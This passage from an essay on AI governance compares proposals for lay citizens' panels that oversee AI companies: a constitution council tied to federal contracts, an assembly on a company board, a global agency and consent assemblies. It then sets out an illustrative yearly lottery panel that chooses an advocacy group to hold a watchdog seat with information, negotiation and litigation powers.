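Landemore also answers that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations built on them and corrected this. But those corrections took a long time, and she proposes starting online because time is short.

### A panel that sets conditions for government contracts

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council for the United States. A lottery would choose 100 people to serve for two years, after three months of training. They would pick three constitutions, or sets of rules for AI models, from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered at least 100,000 signatures. They would not write any themselves. A company that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its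 models on one of the three.

This would give the panel some of the leverage that community groups had over merging banks, because AI companies repeatedly seek government business. Frazier expects other large customers to prefer models that meet the same standard. Choosing among finished texts is also easier for 100 people than drafting one.

However, a company could choose the least strict of the three texts. If the Council picked a strict text, a moderate one and the one OpenAI had submitted, OpenAI could keep its own rules and still qualify. The members could prevent this by choosing only texts that shared certain protections.

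The government's control of the contracts is harder to avoid. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would have a central role in preparing the training, would analyse the submissions, and could recall the Council when a constitution became outdated. The government is also the customer, and may want fewer restrictions than the public does. The campaign group One Project says in *How to Make AI Serve the Public* that the Department of War labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" for refusing to remove safeguards. An administration that used its purchasing power in this way could also ignore a Council that asked for stronger safeguards. The Council would not have much independence unless Congress wrote the contract rule into law.

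### A panel on the company's board

Democracy Without Borders' *Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens’ Assembly* describes a proposal by Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas for OpenAI, whose board was supposed to put humanity first. A citizens' assembly with members from all over the world would either replace the appointed directors or join them.

If the assembly had a board's usual powers, it could see internal documents, stop a launch or dismiss the chief executive. None of the other proposals would give lay people such direct control. But boards sometimes have to act within hours, and 150 people who speak dozens of languages can't meet that quickly. They would have to leave urgent decisions to a few directors or staff, who after a year would know far more than the assembly. Companies with competitors would also worry about giving so many people access to their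 product plans.

The company would have to agree to put an assembly on its board, and might later want to change the arrangement. When OpenAI set out to end its nonprofit's control, charity law gave two attorneys general the power to intervene. An assembly on the board would need an outside official with similar power to protect it.

### A global agency

One Project wants citizens' assemblies to direct a new international agency, the Global AI Assembly. The assemblies would decide what AI should be for and which risks are unacceptable. A body of experts would answer to the assemblies and turn their decisions into technical standards. The proposal is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

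Governments would do most of the enforcing. One Project lists several means, including control of the advanced chips that frontier models need, existing regulation, lawsuits, conditions on subsidies, and public ownership of shares in AI companies. Separating goals from standards makes sense because lay people would judge values and leave the engineering to specialists.

National rivalry is again the main difficulty. One Project's plan can't work without the United States, whose government wants faster AI development. One Project argues that China need not join, because a few democratic countries control the supply of advanced chips. It compares China's absence to the atomic agency's disagreements with the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union helped found that agency. Leaving China out also gives American companies their usual argument against rules, that China will win if they slow down.

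One Project says an assembly can produce policy in weeks. The Snohomish assembly needed three weekends, but its first meeting came ten months after the county council voted for it. It also didn't have to recruit people from around the world or interpret for them. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* suggests running several juries at once, with one on safety, another on the economy, and a further jury to settle conflicts between them. This would save time once the juries existed, but somebody would have to prepare and check more briefings.

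A more modest route goes through the United Nations, which held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Connected by Data, a British non-profit, had earlier proposed five ways to involve citizens worldwide: a public review of AI summits and scientific reports, an independent global assembly, dialogues in different countries, an online process, and adding AI to the agenda of other deliberative exercises. The non-profit now helps run the Citizens' Track campaign. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies calls for "docking points", set times in international meetings when delegates must consider citizens' panels' conclusions. The campaign is more likely to succeed than a new agency because it asks governments for less, but a UN hearing would not bind a company.

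### Consent to the use of data

Kyi and colleagues propose panels for a narrower decision: whether to consent to the use of people's data. Websites now ask each visitor to accept the collection of personal data, and most people click without reading. Asking individuals is also impractical when a company wants to train a model on material that millions of people wrote years ago, and it works badly when one person's data reveals something about another, as a group photograph does.

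A "consent assembly" of randomly chosen people would hear from interested parties and decide whether to consent on behalf of everyone affected, and on what conditions. For example, the assembly might let a company train a model on ten years of posts from a health forum only if the company removed names, excluded posts by children and asked again before using the posts for anything else.

The proposed design has not been tested, and it would let an assembly consent on behalf of people who object. European law requires consent to be specific and unambiguous. If 70 out of 100 strangers consent, a patient who would have refused still has not. Letting people opt out would help if they could find out that their posts were in the collection. A consent assembly would also fail unless a regulator could stop a company that went ahead without permission. Kyi and colleagues point out that Do Not Track,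 a browser signal asking websites not to track users, failed partly because nobody could make websites obey it.

### What the proposals leave to somebody else

These designs supply very different amounts of tripartism's three powers.

| Proposal | Information | Place in negotiations | Right to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness to a slowdown | Essential to the role | The argument does not require one | The argument does not require one |
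| Worldwide consultation | No special access | No | No |
| Constitution Council | Through a federal body | No, but it sets terms for contracts | No |
| Assembly on the board | As much as directors get | Yes, inside the company | No |
| Global AI Assembly | Through its experts | It sets the goals | Left to governments and others |
| Consent assembly | What its witnesses present | It can set conditions | No |

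The proposals leave enforcement to governments, the company or public pressure, and none relies on the panel itself to go to court. Advocacy groups can sue and can monitor companies for years, but nobody authorised them to speak for the public. Combining panels with advocacy groups is an obvious idea, and parts of it have precedents.

### Groups as witnesses and monitors

The easiest way to combine the two is to have advocacy groups argue before a panel. In the Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review, described in *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), a small panel studies a proposal before it goes to a public vote, hears from advocates and experts, and writes a statement explaining the choice to voters. South Korea's reactor panel also relied on campaigners on opposing sides. If a panel reviewed an AI company's safety test, an advocacy group could present the opposing case that the panel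 would otherwise lack, provided the group had the raw results and time to study them.

This arrangement suits a question with only two sides. If a company wants to release a model and the group wants to ban all models of that kind, there may be nobody to argue for a release with stricter limits, even though most of the panel might choose that option. The organiser should therefore invite at least one group that accepts the technology but disputes the safeguards. Some groups may also refuse to take part because doing so would make a company's panel look respectable.

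Groups can also check whether a company carries out what a panel decided. French and Irish campaigners have done this, but each group pursued the recommendations it already liked. A panel could address this by asking which group will track each recommendation. If groups volunteered to track only seven of twelve recommendations, the sponsor could pay a group to track the other five and report to the panel's former members. Payment from an AI company would compromise the monitor, so the money should come from a public body or a fund that the company can't withdraw.

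Some organised groups already support panels. Citizens' Track on AI lists the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and India's Digital Empowerment Foundation among its backers.

### A panel that chooses the watchdog

Tripartism needs some way to choose the advocacy group that takes the third seat. Ayres and Braithwaite mentioned two methods, party manifestos and vouchers. Manifestos would tie the group to whichever party won, and with vouchers, citizens would have to choose between groups they know little about. A panel would have time to compare the groups. Frazier's Council is the closest precedent among the current proposals, since its members also choose between candidates that other people put forward.

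The following yearly procedure is an illustration with invented dates and figures. It assumes a law has created a regulator for AI companies and a third-party seat with all three powers.

1. In January, groups apply for the seat. Each publishes the names of its large donors, shows that its members elect its leaders, and lists the company promises it would check. Groups that take money from AI companies or their major shareholders can't apply.
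2. In February, a lottery picks 30 new members for a panel of 60. The other 30 stay for a second and final year, so half of the panel remembers what the groups said last time.
3. In March, the panel meets for two weekends. The group that holds the seat explains what it did during the year. Its rivals, the regulator and the companies question it. An auditor who has read the secret files tells the panel whether the group's account is accurate.
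4. The panel ranks the groups in a secret ballot. The winner gets the seat, with public money for lawyers and technical staff. The next two become reserves, whose security-cleared specialists can read the same files but can't negotiate or sue.
5. For the rest of the year, the winner publishes a record of each breach it finds and what it did about it. Two thirds of the panel can dismiss it early and promote the first reserve.

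Suppose a company promises to test a model on 100 people but releases it in June after testing it on 80, and the regulator is ready to accept an apology. The group in the seat can insist that any settlement require the company to repeat the test, and can sue if the regulator settles without that requirement. If the group does nothing, either of the two reserves, which will have seen the same records, can tell the panel in March that it would have acted.

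The reserves make capture more expensive. In the earlier example, evading the rules is worth $7m to a company, and winning over each overseer costs $2m. With a regulator and one permanent group, the company spends $4m and comes out $3m ahead. If it also has to silence two reserves, it spends $8m and loses $1m. But if one foundation funds both reserves, a single payment might influence both. The company would then spend $6m and come out $1m ahead. The panel therefore needs the donor lists, and should not choose reserves that share a large funder.

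### What the yearly vote would and would not fix

The procedure makes up for several weaknesses of each body. The advocacy group can remember the company's past conduct, hire lawyers and stay with a case, which a temporary panel can't. Rival groups can see the evidence, as Ayres and Braithwaite's idea of contestable guardianship requires. Secrecy about AI would otherwise prevent this. A group that sues over trivial matters has to defend its record before people who don't depend on its donors. The company can't court the panel's 30 new members in advance.

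The group would also gain some public authority, although less than an elected official has. Its mandate would come from 60 people and from the legislature that set up the lottery. A panel of 60 has no room for many small minorities, but a yearly draw lets them take turns. In an example from *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026), two groups compete for a panel's last seat, and one gets it on the first panel and the other on the next.

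Other weaknesses remain. The members still have to trust the auditor about anything secret, so a company might try to influence their choice through the auditor. Whoever writes the entry rules and the briefing could exclude an inconvenient group by setting a minimum budget or length of service. The members may also choose a large charity with a good speaker over a better investigator who presents badly.

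With a yearly deadline, a group that wanted to keep its seat might file a dramatic lawsuit shortly beforehand and put off a dull but important inspection. Longer terms would reduce this risk but give the company more time to win the group over.

Choosing only one winner could also leave some dangers unmonitored. If 35 of the 60 members cared most about children's safety, they could give the seat to a child-safety group every year, and nobody with the right to sue would check tests for biological weapons. Separate seats for different subjects would solve this but cost more. The company would also have to negotiate with more groups, any one of which could block a sensible agreement.

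People who believe in organised campaigning could object to the whole arrangement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises theorists of deliberation for promising a democracy in which calm reasoning replaces ordinary political conflict. On this view, a group should get its power from members who have organised for years, and 60 strangers should not be able to take it away in a weekend. A group might also soften its demands to please the panel. This is a real drawback, but a group that lost the vote would lose only its seat, and could still campaign, lobby and sue under other laws.

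Supporters of lotteries could object that the procedure would hand enforcement to professional campaigners, who have to please donors. One Project values citizens' assemblies partly because they "have no donors to please". But a panel that kept the enforcement powers for itself would depend on its own secretariat, and if the members dismissed a bad director, no rival organisation already familiar with the files could take over.

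The procedure also depends on a regulator that the United States lacks. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are setting up a body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate safety tests and incident reports. They say they modelled it on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin objects that the brokers' system works only because a government agency supervises it, and that the AI companies' version has no such supervisor. A panel could choose a group to attend the new body's meetings, but the companies would be free to stop inviting it.
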